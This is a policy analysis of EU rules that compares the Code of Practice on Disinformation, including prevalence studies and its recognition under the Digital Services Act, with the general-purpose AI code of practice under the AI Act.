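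TrustLab (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence and Sources of Disinformation*, studied six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain. In each of three rounds, its analysts picked 40 false claims then circulating in each country and turned them into search terms. Using new accounts, they searched for these terms on each platform and collected up to five posts per search. They checked the resulting 6,155 posts for false or misleading information. The share containing it, which TrustLab calls "discoverability", was 43% on Twitter, 31% on Facebook and 8% on YouTube.

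Those numbers measure what people find when they search for a subject that attracts falsehoods, not what they see in their feeds, where most people come across posts. TrustLab acknowledged this and attributed it to its limited budget and lack of access to the platforms' data. All the platforms except Twitter funded the study, and Twitter came out worst. This could suggest bias, but TrustLab says it designed the method without the platforms' input, and Facebook, whose owner was one of the funders, came second worst.

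TrustLab's second study, *A Comparative Analysis of the Prevalence of Misinformation and Sources of Disinformation* (2024), ran in May and June 2024. It added France and tripled the sample to 18,385 posts. It left out X, formerly Twitter, which was no longer a signatory. Facebook had the highest discoverability this time, and YouTube again had the lowest. TrustLab also recorded whether a platform had attached a warning, a link to a fact-check or another visible sign to the false posts. It found none on 95% of them. This is probably the best evidence on labelling, because it measures the share of false posts that have a label. It doesn't cover action that users cannot see, such as showing a post to fewer people.

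Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, leads a more ambitious project with other fact-checkers and a Spanish university. The project is funded by the European Media and Information Fund, which Google supports financially. Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2025) contains the first results, based on data from spring 2025. The *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (March 2026) covers October 2025.

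For the October measurement, the team gathered about 3.3 million posts in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. It used around 100 search terms in each language. Half were neutral, such as "migrants", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam". After filtering out irrelevant material with software, the team drew 500 posts per platform in each country. A post's chance of selection rose in proportion to its views, so the sample reflects what people watched. For example, a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000.

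Fact-checkers then sorted the posts into categories. Science Feedback defines prevalence as false or misleading posts as a share of all posts rated false or misleading, credible, or unverifiable (mostly opinion). A broader measure adds abusive posts and "borderline" ones, which support a false story without stating anything clearly untrue.

| Platform | False or misleading posts | 95% confidence interval | Broader measure |
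|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 22.6–27.5% | 43.2% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 13.2–16.8% | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 10.6–13.9% | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% | 9.0–12.2% | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 6.5–9.2% | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0.5–1.5% | 4.1% |

The confidence intervals account for sampling error and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of search terms, which might also have affected the figures.

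TikTok's 25% is the share of false videos among those on five contentious subjects, not among all TikTok videos. If a tenth of what someone watched concerned those subjects, false videos about them would make up about 2.5% of their viewing.

Comparing the table with the grades for reporting suggests that the quality of a company's reports is a poor guide to how much disinformation is on its platform. TikTok received some of the best grades from Botan and Meyer but has the highest prevalence, while LinkedIn's owner received the worst grades and LinkedIn has the lowest prevalence. LinkedIn's low prevalence may be due to its use for professional contacts, which gives people more reason to be careful about what they post.

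The ranking also depends heavily on the method. TrustLab's 2023 study put TikTok among the platforms with low discoverability and Twitter at the top, whereas Science Feedback found the highest prevalence on TikTok and put X fourth. The two years between the studies may explain part of the difference, as may their methods, since TrustLab sampled search results and Science Feedback gave more weight to widely seen posts.

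Between spring and October 2025, prevalence rose from about 20% to 25% on TikTok and from about 8.5% to 12% on YouTube, and stayed roughly the same on Facebook, Instagram and X. Only TikTok and YouTube gave the team access to their data interfaces for the October measurement, so the change in how the team collected posts could account for some or all of the increase. Of the six platforms, only LinkedIn supplied the random sample of posts that the team had requested under the DSA.

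Science Feedback also found that accounts on X that repeatedly shared false information got about ten times as many interactions per post, relative to their number of followers, as credible accounts did, up from about four times in the spring. TrustLab's 2024 study found that posts from disinformation accounts got less engagement than others on every platform it covered, but it did not cover X or adjust for followers. Science Feedback's ratio probably exaggerates the advantage of sharing false information, because accounts that do so have smaller audiences on average, and small accounts often get more interactions per follower whatever they post.

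The same study includes a rare check on demonetisation. On YouTube, 81% of the eligible channels that repeatedly shared false information appeared to be earning money, compared with 90% of the credible ones. On Facebook, the figures were 22% and 51%. Science Feedback concludes that the companies' policies are not working as intended, and the figures are hard to reconcile with a vigorous policy, especially on YouTube. However, the team could class an account as low-credibility after as few as two false posts. The code calls for companies to bar only those who systematically break the companies' own rules, so many of these channels may have earned money without any breach of the code.

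The October measurement added a count of AI-generated material, which made up 24% of the false or misleading posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Across all the platforms, only 16.5% of such AI-generated posts were visibly labelled as synthetic.

### Whether the code made a difference

The European Commission's announcements have emphasised the information disclosed under the code. In 2023, the Commission presented TrustLab's pilot as the first set of structural indicators and said that they gave insight into disinformation on the platforms. It has also highlighted the chapters in which companies describe what they did about elections and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. This emphasis is partly justified, given how little national data was available to regulators in 2019. By 2024, outsiders could at least look up how many labels Facebook had applied in the EU, even if they found the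 number uninformative.

A stronger argument for European rules is that Meta kept its fact-checking programme in the EU after announcing in January 2025 that it would end the one in the United States. Botan thinks that Meta kept it because it had to, and that only the DSA protects European fact-checking. If so, the law is the main reason Meta kept the programme, although the code may have helped by spelling out what cooperation with fact-checkers should involve.

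None of this shows that the code reduced disinformation, because none of the studies described here compares what happened with what would have happened without the code. Nobody took a comparable measurement before the companies signed in June 2022. TrustLab's first figures date from 2023, when the companies had already begun to carry out their promises, and Science Feedback's method is too different to extend those figures. The supply of falsehoods also rises and falls with wars and elections, so even a clear drop might have had another cause.

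X left the code in May 2023, but comparing it with signatories' platforms is weak evidence of the code's effect, because X has different users and the DSA applies to it whether or not it signs a code. In October 2025, X had a lower prevalence of false posts than Facebook or TikTok, both run by signatories. But it was also the only platform where accounts that repeatedly shared false information gained followers significantly faster than credible ones, at about 3.5 times the rate.

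Science Feedback happened to measure the prevalence of misinformation once before and once after the code was recognised under the DSA. Prevalence did not clearly fall on any of the five largest services it studied, but three months is a short time for a legal change to alter what people see.

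## What recognition under the Digital Services Act changed

Recognition changed the consequences of signing the disinformation code. Until July 2025, a very large platform that broke a commitment in the code risked bad publicity and perhaps criticism at a meeting of the Task-force. Now an independent auditor has to check whether the platform keeps its commitments, and the Commission may consider the result when it judges whether the platform has met its legal duty to reduce systemic risks.

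| | Before 1 July 2025 | Since 1 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joining and leaving | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Outside checks on very large platforms | Researchers and regulators read the companies' reports | The law also requires a yearly independent audit |
| Checks inside those companies | No duty under the DSA | Compliance officers must monitor the commitments |
| Review of the code | The Commission reviewed it by choice | The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services must evaluate it regularly and publish their conclusions |
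| Weight in a DSA case | No formal status | A "relevant benchmark" for companies that keep to the code in full |

The compliance officers could matter more than their place in the table suggests. Under Article 41 of the DSA, every very large platform needs a compliance team that is independent of the people who run the service. The head of the team reports directly to the company's top management, which must approve any removal. The team now has to monitor whether the company meets its commitments under the code as well as its legal duties, so a product manager who wants to drop a fact-checking label may have to persuade a compliance officer first.

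### From request to recognition

In July 2024 the Board and the Commission urged signatories to "proceed swiftly" with turning the code into a formal DSA code, Euronews (2024) reported. The signatories requested this change in October 2024, according to *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (Hermanns, 2025). They submitted the last of their documents in January 2025.

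Applying for recognition gave platforms a chance to reduce their commitments. Under the preamble to the Code of Conduct on Disinformation, each signatory could file a revised list of commitments with its request, and the Commission and the Board would base their assessment on the revised lists. Jahangir (2025) reports in *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* that Democracy Reporting International found platforms had cut the number of measures they accepted by 31% between 2022 and 2025. The Commission published the new lists on 22 January and endorsed the code three weeks later.

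Regulators knew that platforms were pulling back. At its last meeting before the endorsement, the Board discussed Meta's announcements about fact-checking and heard an update on the code, according to the European Commission.

On 13 February 2025, the Commission issued an opinion and the Board issued conclusions, both finding that the code met the conditions in Article 45 of the DSA. After the hate speech code, it was the second code to join the DSA framework (King, O'Keeffe and English, 2025, *EU’s Code of Conduct on Disinformation Integrated into DSA*). The signatories had asked for recognition to start on 1 July, which aligned the new audits with those the DSA already required and gave platforms another four and a half months before auditors could examine their commitments.

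### The tests in Article 45

Article 45 contains five main tests for a code:

- It should contribute to the proper application of the DSA, for example by dealing with a systemic risk.
- It should set out specific objectives clearly.
- It should contain key performance indicators that measure whether it is achieving those objectives.
- It should take account of the needs and interests of everyone affected, and of citizens in particular.
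- Its participants should report regularly on what they have done and what came of it, as measured against the indicators.

The disinformation code easily passes the test on regular reporting, since the largest signatories report every six months. The test on indicators is much harder for it to pass, and a strict examiner could have failed it there, because most of the code's figures count a company's own actions and the structural indicators were still incomplete.

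Article 45 requires the Commission and the Board only to "aim to ensure" that codes have these features. This left them room to approve a code that was still unfinished, and they attached recommendations to it. The European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* summarises these recommendations.

One recommendation from the Commission and the Board was that signatories promptly finish the rapid response system and extend it to all national elections and to crises. Fact-checkers and civil society groups use the system to alert platforms to urgent posts that they consider a threat to an election. The Commission called the system "a very effective tool", but its announcement contains no figures on how many alerts platforms received or what they did about them.

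Another recommendation was that platforms supply the data needed to fill gaps in their reports and to develop the structural indicators, including new ones. This was a tacit admission that the code still lacked a good measure of its success. Recognition did not depend on the signatories following the recommendations.

Article 45 meets the Council of Europe's criteria for successful codes reasonably well on targets and public reporting, but it is weak on sanctions. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the Board "may invite" them to take the necessary action, and the article sets no fine for ignoring the invitation.

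The Commission and the Board must keep evaluating the code. EU DisinfoLab (2026) complained in July 2026 that the code had not come up at the Board's most recent meeting. This suggests that the code was not among the regulators' most pressing concerns a year after recognition, though one meeting's agenda is weak evidence of neglect.

### What "relevant benchmark" means

The phrase "relevant benchmark" comes from the Commission's and the code signatories' descriptions of recognition, and its legal basis is modest. It does not appear in Article 35, Article 45 or the two recitals that deal most directly with codes. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they cannot create a duty on their own.

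Article 35(1) lists measures that a platform's response to systemic risks "may include, where applicable", and mentions codes of conduct only in point (h). Cooperating with other platforms through a code is therefore one option, like changing the recommendation system or hiring more moderators.

Recital 103 confirms that codes are voluntary and that public oversight should not impair the freedom to decide whether to take part. Under Recital 104, adherence to and compliance with a code on disinformation "may be considered as an appropriate risk mitigating measure", but taking part in a code and carrying it out "should not in itself presume compliance" with the DSA.

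When a very large platform adheres to the code in full and keeps its promises, the Commission may use the code as a relevant benchmark for judging whether the platform has done enough about disinformation under Article 35. The Commission can give the platform credit for keeping to the code but can still find that its measures were inadequate.

A benchmark in this sense is easy to confuse with stronger legal devices:

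| Device | Effect if a company follows the rule | Effect if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | The law protects the company from liability | The company loses that protection |
| Presumption of conformity | Regulators assume that the company complies until someone shows otherwise | The company must show compliance in another way |
| Legal duty | The company has met that duty | The company has broken the law |
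| Relevant benchmark | The company has evidence in its favour, which the Commission may accept or reject | The company needs other evidence, but has not broken the law merely by staying outside the code |

The disinformation code offers neither a safe harbour nor a presumption of conformity. Under the DSA's safe harbour, a company that hosts other people's posts is generally not liable for illegal material it does not know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. Presumptions of conformity are found in EU product law. If a toy maker follows the official European standards, its toys are presumed to meet the safety requirements those standards cover, and an authority that disagrees has to show that they do not.

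The documents also differ on what a platform must do to earn credit. Recital 104 requires it to adhere to the code and comply with it, while the Commission's announcement refers to "full adherence". The code's preamble sets a lower bar, treating *signing up* to all relevant commitments as a possible way to reduce risk. A company could in principle meet that condition without carrying out any of the commitments, but it could not rely on the preamble for long, because the preamble also provides that the DSA prevails wherever the code and the DSA overlap.

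The code also uses "benchmark" in a less formal sense. When auditors check a platform's commitments, the platform gives them the "benchmarks" it uses to measure its own compliance. These are internal targets that can differ between companies, and the Commission did not endorse them by recognising the code.

### Three platforms under Article 35

Suppose that in the week before an election, users of three very large video platforms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, post videos with the wrong voting date. Without countermeasures, those videos would get 2 million views on each platform.

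Alder has signed every commitment relevant to its service. It sends suspicious videos to fact-checkers and labels the false ones, but the labels appear after the videos have had 1.5 million views. Birch has signed the commitments on advertising and fake accounts but not those on fact-checking. It lets users write corrective notes, which appear after the false videos have had 1.3 million views. Cedar has signed none of the commitments. It stops recommending new videos about voting dates until its staff have checked them, and the false ones get only 300,000 views.

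| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code commitments accepted | All relevant ones | Some | None |
| Views of false videos without a warning | 1.5 million | 1.3 million | 300,000 |
| Scope of the yearly audit | DSA duties and all the relevant commitments | DSA duties and the commitments it accepted | DSA duties |
| Use of the code as a benchmark | Yes, if it kept its promises | Doubtful | No |
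| Main thing to show under Article 35 | That its late labels are effective enough | That its notes work without professional fact-checks | That its own system works without holding back too much accurate material |

Alder has the best paperwork but the worst result. It can cite the code as evidence that it acted responsibly, and the Commission may well give it credit. Even though Alder signed every commitment, the Commission could still ask why it did not work faster or change its recommendations, because three-quarters of the views came before the labels.

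Birch has to explain in its subscription document why the fact-checking commitments are not relevant to its service. That may be difficult, because it hosts the sort of video that fact-checkers examine. EFCSN's *Platforms recognize that disinformation is a big systemic risk* (2025) argues that the code has value under the DSA only if signatories carry out all the commitments relevant to them. This is a fair reading of the preamble, although EFCSN's members would gain from more fact-checking. If the Commission takes the same view, Birch cannot claim to meet the benchmark by listing the commitments it did accept. It could still satisfy Article 35 by showing that its notes are effective.

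Cedar may have the strongest case of the three, although it has signed nothing. It still has to assess its risks every year, document its measures and pay for an audit of its compliance with its DSA duties. If the Commission invited it to join the code and it refused, it would be wise to explain its refusal properly. It must also consider freedom of expression. If its system held back 5 million views of accurate videos to prevent 1.7 million views of false ones, the Commission might find the measure disproportionate.

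Several commentators describe a stricter rule for platforms like Cedar. Democracy Reporting International says that platforms outside a code must show that their own measures are equally or more effective. Interface's *Soft Law, Hard Risks* (2025) says that non-signatories must prove that they meet equivalent standards. Stephan Mündges of EFCSN told Jahangir much the same, adding that if Meta replaced fact-checkers with user-written notes in Europe, it would have to show that the notes were effective.

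Mündges is right about effectiveness, but Article 35 doesn't require a platform's measures to be equivalent to the code's. It requires Cedar to deal effectively with the risks on its own service, and a small set of well-chosen measures might do that without matching each of the code's 43 commitments. In practice the Commission may well compare Cedar's measures with the code's, because it has few other detailed descriptions of what a responsible platform does about disinformation.

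### Whether platforms cite the code

Some platforms refer to the code in their risk assessments. The Board and the Commission published their first joint report on systemic risks in late 2025, and EFCSN quotes the report's finding that "some providers made references" to codes of conduct, including the disinformation code and its measures. The quoted passage does not include the providers' names or number.

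The joint report covers the first round of published risk assessments, which came out in November 2024, before the code had any formal status under the DSA. Companies were citing the code even then, so their citations are not evidence that recognition changed their behaviour. Citing it takes them little effort, since they already write long reports on how they carry it out.

A citation also does not show that the measures worked. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the rights group Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy, examined the risk assessments that seven services published in November 2025. The companies listed many measures but gave no baseline figures, no measurable outcomes and no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The two organisations also graded the reports on how well outsiders could assess the measures. Meta's got "very weak", the lowest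 of five grades, and Google's and LinkedIn's got "weak". The grades are the opinions of advocacy organisations, but readers can confirm in the published assessments that the figures are missing.

*From First to Second Iteration* also criticises the joint report, which explicitly offers no guidance on compliance and does not judge whether any platform complied. The report therefore does little to help platforms work out how much credit the code will earn them.

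### Voluntary in law, obligatory in practice?

Twitter left the code in May 2023. "I know the code is voluntary but make no mistake", responded Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, before promising vigorous and urgent scrutiny of Twitter's compliance with EU law. To two legal scholars, the remark exposed a contradiction. Vander Maelen and Griffin, in *Twitter’s retreat from the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, published that June, asked whether a code is really voluntary if leaving it attracts the attention of a regulator with the power to impose large fines. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

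1. The duties in Articles 34 and 35 are so broad that a platform cannot be sure what satisfies them, and the Commission has wide discretion in applying them.
2. Following a code is a recognised way to meet those duties, and also to put things right after a breach.
3. A platform that refuses to join a code without a proper explanation, or fails an audit of its commitments, gives the Commission evidence to use against it.
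4. The Commission and the Board influence what a code contains, choose whom to invite, and decide whether its commitments are enough.

Vander Maelen and Griffin conclude that codes are voluntary in law but that very large platforms are nearly obliged to follow them. Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, puts it more strongly, calling participation "all but inescapable" for these platforms. Both scholars think legal backing could make codes more effective than the weak earlier versions, but they worry about near-binding rules being made through informal negotiation.

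The duties are broad, and the joint report on systemic risks did not make "reasonable, proportionate and effective" more precise. But vagueness can also help a platform, because the Commission may find it harder to prove that a company did too little if nobody has said how much is enough. Article 35(3) also lets the Commission publish guidelines on particular risks, so the code is not the only source of detail. According to EFCSN, the Commission's guidelines already name independent fact-checking as an effective measure.

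The rewards for following a code are smaller than has been argued. Under Recital 104, following a code does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. Griffin explains that a platform found in breach must draw up an action plan, which may include a commitment to join a code. The Commission must take that commitment into account when it evaluates the plan. This helps a company that has already broken the law, but it gives other companies little reason to sign.

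Signing also carries a risk that Vander Maelen and Griffin largely leave out. Auditors check only the code commitments that a company has accepted, so every extra commitment is another one that it can fail to keep. A cautious lawyer might advise a platform to stay in the code but accept as few commitments as possible. The cuts of January 2025, just before the commitments became auditable, fit this explanation, but there are others. Google, Microsoft and TikTok said they had dropped the commitments on political advertising because they ban such ads, and American companies had a new government in Washington that was hostile to European regulation.

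Platforms that refuse to take part face a limited threat. Under recital 104, a refusal "could be taken into account, where relevant", if the Commission has invited the company to take part and the company has not properly explained itself. A company with a good explanation therefore faces fairly little risk. The recital does not mention companies that join and then decline individual commitments. A failed audit puts more pressure on a company, because it must tell the Commission how it is responding to the auditor's recommendations, but it is not fined automatically.

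Regulators have considerable influence over the text of codes. Griffin writes that private companies hold the pen, although the Commission "might certainly provide the ink". The Commission's 2021 guidance shaped much of the 2022 code, but the signatories promised less on advertising money than the Commission had asked for. In 2025 the Commission endorsed the code even though platforms had just withdrawn many of their promises. If the Commission could dictate terms, it would probably have insisted on more.

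The argument explains why companies join better than it explains what they promise. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were all still signatories when the Commission endorsed the code, and they may have stayed partly to avoid the embarrassment and attention that leaving would bring. But platforms as a group had withdrawn from almost a third of the measures they once accepted, which suggests they felt much more pressure to be signatories than to sign any particular commitment.

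### The free-speech objection

If codes are obligatory in practice, officials could use them to restrict speech that they have no power to ban. Vander Maelen and Griffin raise this possibility themselves. The Commission could threaten to investigate a platform for doing too little about disinformation, and the platform might then "voluntarily" suppress lawful but politically controversial posts. The people who wrote them might never find out why they lost their audience.

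Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee have made a much harsher version of this charge. They argue that the DSA and its supposedly voluntary codes let European officials push American companies into censoring political speech, including speech by Americans.

The Commission answers that the code's measures combat disinformation "while fully upholding free speech". Much in the texts supports this. Article 35 of the DSA requires platforms to pay particular attention to how their measures affect fundamental rights, and Article 34 lists harm to freedom of expression among the systemic risks they must assess. A platform that deleted lawful posts on a large scale would therefore create one of the risks it is supposed to reduce. Experts who spoke to Jahangir pointed out that the code and the DSA aim to reduce the risks platforms create and do not mandate the removal of content. Many of the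 code's commitments, such as publishing data for researchers or identifying the sponsors of political ads, do not restrict anyone's opinions.

These safeguards do not fully answer the objection, because it concerns informal pressure, which may not appear in the text of a code. The Commission helps to shape the code, chairs its Task-force and enforces the DSA against the same companies. Because it can fine them, they may treat its suggestions as instructions. Griffin cites an early Commission publication on reducing systemic risks, which dealt with Russian disinformation and clearly indicated that platforms should remove more of it. Free-speech scholars criticised the Commission for using the DSA to press for the removal of lawful material.

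A platform can also silence people without removing their posts. If it stops recommending a post or cuts off its author's advertising income, it may shrink the author's audience almost as much as deletion would. The code has covered false claims shared in good faith since 2022, so some of those authors will believe what they wrote. Under the rapid response system, outside groups can flag posts they see as a threat to an election, and a platform in a hurry may find it easier to take a post down than to investigate.

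Since 2023, many platforms have dropped their fact-checking commitments and still received the Commission's endorsement. This counts against the strongest version of the charge, that the code gave officials the power to dictate what platforms suppress. But companies may have felt less free in earlier years, before the change of government in Washington gave them a powerful ally. It is also weak evidence about individual posts, since officials could fail to get companies to sign broad commitments and still get a particular video removed.

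If platforms published every alert they received through the rapid response system, with the name of the group that sent it, the rule the post had allegedly broken and the action taken, outsiders could check how often platforms removed lawful posts and whether the system is as effective as the Commission says.

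## What signing the general-purpose AI code brings

A company that signs the GPAI code gets a recognised way to show the European Commission that it complies with the AI Act, along with a promise of less paperwork and a more cooperative regulator. Like a signatory of the disinformation code, it does not get a presumption of conformity. The two codes differ more in how the law treats companies that don't join. A very large platform that declines an invitation to join the disinformation code may have to explain why, whereas a provider of general-purpose models that doesn't follow the GPAI code must show the Commission that it meets its duties by other adequate means.

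### The duties behind the three chapters

The GPAI code has 12 commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, compared with 43 in the disinformation code. Each of the GPAI code's three chapters corresponds to particular duties in the AI Act.

- **Transparency.** Most providers must document how they trained and tested their models and give the AI Office the documentation on request. They must also tell companies that build products on a model what it can and cannot do. The chapter supplies a form for recording all this. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both duties, unless the model has systemic risk.
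- **Copyright.** Every provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must find and respect notices in which authors or publishers reserve their rights over the mining of their work.
- **Safety and security.** This chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, which in the AI Act means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

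According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law requires providers in the last group to evaluate their models, including by attacking them on purpose to find weaknesses, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training, but the code has no chapter on this duty. The AI Office wrote a separate template for the summary, which providers must use even if they don't sign the code.

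### Three ways to show compliance

Article 53(4) of the Act gives providers three ways to show that they meet the duties in Article 53(1) (European Commission, *Article 53*, current wording). Article 55(2) gives the same three options for models with systemic risk (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*).

A provider may rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. A provider that follows neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

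A newspaper might put a machine-readable notice on its website reserving its rights over AI training on its articles. A provider that has signed the code can show that it followed the copyright chapter. A provider that has not signed has to describe its own method of finding such notices and persuade the Commission that the method works. If a harmonised standard for finding them existed, a provider could follow it and be presumed to comply.

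No standard is available yet. The code was meant to be temporary, but months after publishing it the Commission had not even requested a standard to replace it, so the code may remain in use for years.

The Commission's guidelines allow the AI Office to take a provider's adherence to the code into account when it monitors compliance, but they rule out a presumption of conformity, PYMNTS reported. Formally, the Commission could therefore find that a company had followed the whole code and still broken the Act. In practice it would struggle to make that case, because it has itself declared the code adequate. It could much more easily argue that the company had not really carried out what it signed.

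### How thirteen experts came to write it

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not include codes of practice for AI models. The idea apparently came from a paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November 2023. They opposed putting untested rules on these models into law and suggested "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. The Act eventually made the duties mandatory but left the code voluntary.

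The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, nine months after the Act entered into force. The AI Office chose thirteen experts to serve unpaid as chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups. Most belonged to institutions outside the EU, such as Stanford and the universities of Oxford and Montréal. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and delivered the final text more than two months late.

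This was an unusual way to write EU rules. Companies and their associations normally draft codes of conduct themselves, and European standards bodies work by consensus. The experts did not need consensus and adopted some rules that many participants had opposed, whereas the disinformation code's signatories could leave out anything they would not accept.

The companies still had more influence than anyone else outside the Commission. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, whereas most other participants met the chairs only in large plenary sessions where few could speak. The law supports some difference in treatment. According to the European Commission's *Recital 116* page, all providers could be invited to take part in drawing up a code, while the AI Office could consult civil society "where appropriate". Providers also had leverage because a code that no leading company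 signed would have been of little use to the AI Office.

### "Adequate" and "approved"

On 1 August 2025, a day before the duties began to apply, the Commission published its opinion that the code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which represents the member states, reached the same conclusion in a separate assessment.

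The Commission and the AI Board made these assessments only three weeks after the final text came out, before any company had put it into practice, so they could judge only the wording. The Sounding Board had been in the same position with the first disinformation code in 2018, and its verdict was scathing. The GPAI code passed a different test, which was whether it covered the duties in the Act. A code can cover every duty on paper and still do little to make models safer. Article 56 therefore also requires regular checks on whether the code is achieving its objectives.

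The assessments left it unclear whether the code was "approved", the term used in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The original Article 56(6), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, contained two procedures that might have counted as approval. In one, the AI Office and the Board assessed whether the code was adequate. In the other, the Commission could approve the code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law, and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.

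For a time, the Commission's documents were inconsistent about what would give the code legal effect. Its questions and answers on the code made this depend on an implementing act, while its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, treated a positive assessment as enough. The Act also did not explain what general validity would do. On one reading, it would have made the code the only accepted way to show compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign it.

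In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed the Commission's power to approve codes by implementing act, apparently before the Commission had used it for the GPAI code. According to Recital 41, formal approval is unnecessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and grant no presumption of conformity. The recital adds that providers should be able to rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate.

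The amendment has minor drafting flaws. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although the procedure for approving one has been removed, and the recital cites Article 54(2) where it apparently means Article 55(2). The AI Board also has a smaller role, because the Commission now makes the assessment alone, although it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Almost nothing has changed for companies that have already signed.

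Under Article 56(9) of the AI Act, the Commission may impose common rules through an implementing act if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The date seems to apply only to finishing the code, so the Commission might still impose common rules if the AI Office later finds the code inadequate. Article 41 also lets the Commission adopt common specifications for general-purpose models if harmonised standards are missing or insufficient, as the Portuguese government's list *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts* notes.

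These powers probably helped get the code finished, because a company that disliked a draft had to consider that the Commission might write the next version without its input.

### What the Commission promises signatories

The Commission's main promise to companies that adhere to the code is that it will focus enforcement on monitoring whether they keep to it, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. Companies that do not adhere to the code can expect more requests for information. They must also report to the AI Office on how they intend to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. When setting a fine for a signatory that has broken the law, the Commission may count in the company's favour the commitments it has carried out.

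The AI Office promised signatories leniency for the first year, from August 2025. If they did not fully implement their commitments immediately, it would not treat them as having broken those commitments. It would assume they were acting in good faith and help them comply. This leniency ended when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Omnibus did not change the August 2027 deadline for models that were on the market before the duties began.

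The promises rest on guidelines that are not legally binding. The European Commission acknowledges that it will have to assess each case individually and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it has also announced that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and companies would soon be less willing to sign codes if it ignored its own published policy.

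Signatories can also discuss what the code requires in the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up to help them apply it consistently. The AI Office chairs the taskforce. The disinformation code has a similar Task-force, but it includes fact-checkers and civil society groups as well as platforms. Only model providers can sign the GPAI code, so no signatory has the job of scrutinising the others.

Signing makes it clearer to a company what the regulator expects, but it also makes the company's failures easier to spot, a drawback that the Commission's promises tend to obscure. The Act requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and an outsider may find it hard to tell whether a company has done enough. The code's safety chapter turns this duty into specific tasks, including sending the AI Office a framework for managing risks and a report on the model. The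 AI Office will know if a signatory's report does not arrive, and can use that against the company.

Breaking a commitment in the code is not automatically illegal. The code helps providers meet their duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens", as quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. A signatory that skips a measure loses its best evidence of compliance. It could still try to show that it met the underlying duty by other means, but it would first have to explain why it had committed to a different measure.

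### The two codes compared

| | Disinformation code | GPAI code |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The signatories, following Commission guidance | Thirteen independent experts, whom the AI Office selected |
| Underlying legal duty | None in 2018; now Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA | Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act |
| Effect of signing | Evidence that the Commission may consider; yearly audits of the commitments a very large platform accepted | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and enforcement that focuses on adherence to the code |
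| Presumption of conformity | No | No |
| Assessment of adequacy | Commission and European Board for Digital Services, February 2025 | Commission and AI Board, August 2025; since July 2026 the Commission decides, after hearing the Board |
| Partial signature | A company may decline any commitment or measure it considers irrelevant to its services | A company may sign some chapters and must show other means of compliance for the rest |
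| Fallback | The DSA's duties apply directly, and the Commission may issue guidelines | The AI Act's duties apply directly, and the Commission may impose common rules |

The codes were less alike when they began than they look in the table. The disinformation code began in 2018 and acquired a legal duty, an assessment and a fallback only over the following seven years, whereas the GPAI code had all three from the start.

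### A law before a code

When the first platforms signed the disinformation code, no EU law told them how to deal with disinformation, so the code had to settle both what platforms should do and how. The experts who wrote the GPAI code started from duties that Parliament and governments had already agreed. Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) therefore describes the code as preparation for binding obligations and a straightforward way to start complying with them.

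A clear advantage of this order is that a company that leaves the GPAI code today keeps all its legal duties. Twitter left the disinformation code in May 2023, three months before the DSA's duties began to apply to the first very large platforms, so for those months it had no commitments under the code and few legal duties. Some of the AI Act's duties are also more definite than their counterparts in the DSA. Article 35 of the DSA lists measures that platforms can choose from but does not require any particular one. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a provider that has never subjected its most advanced model to adversarial testing has broken the law, whether or not it has signed the code.

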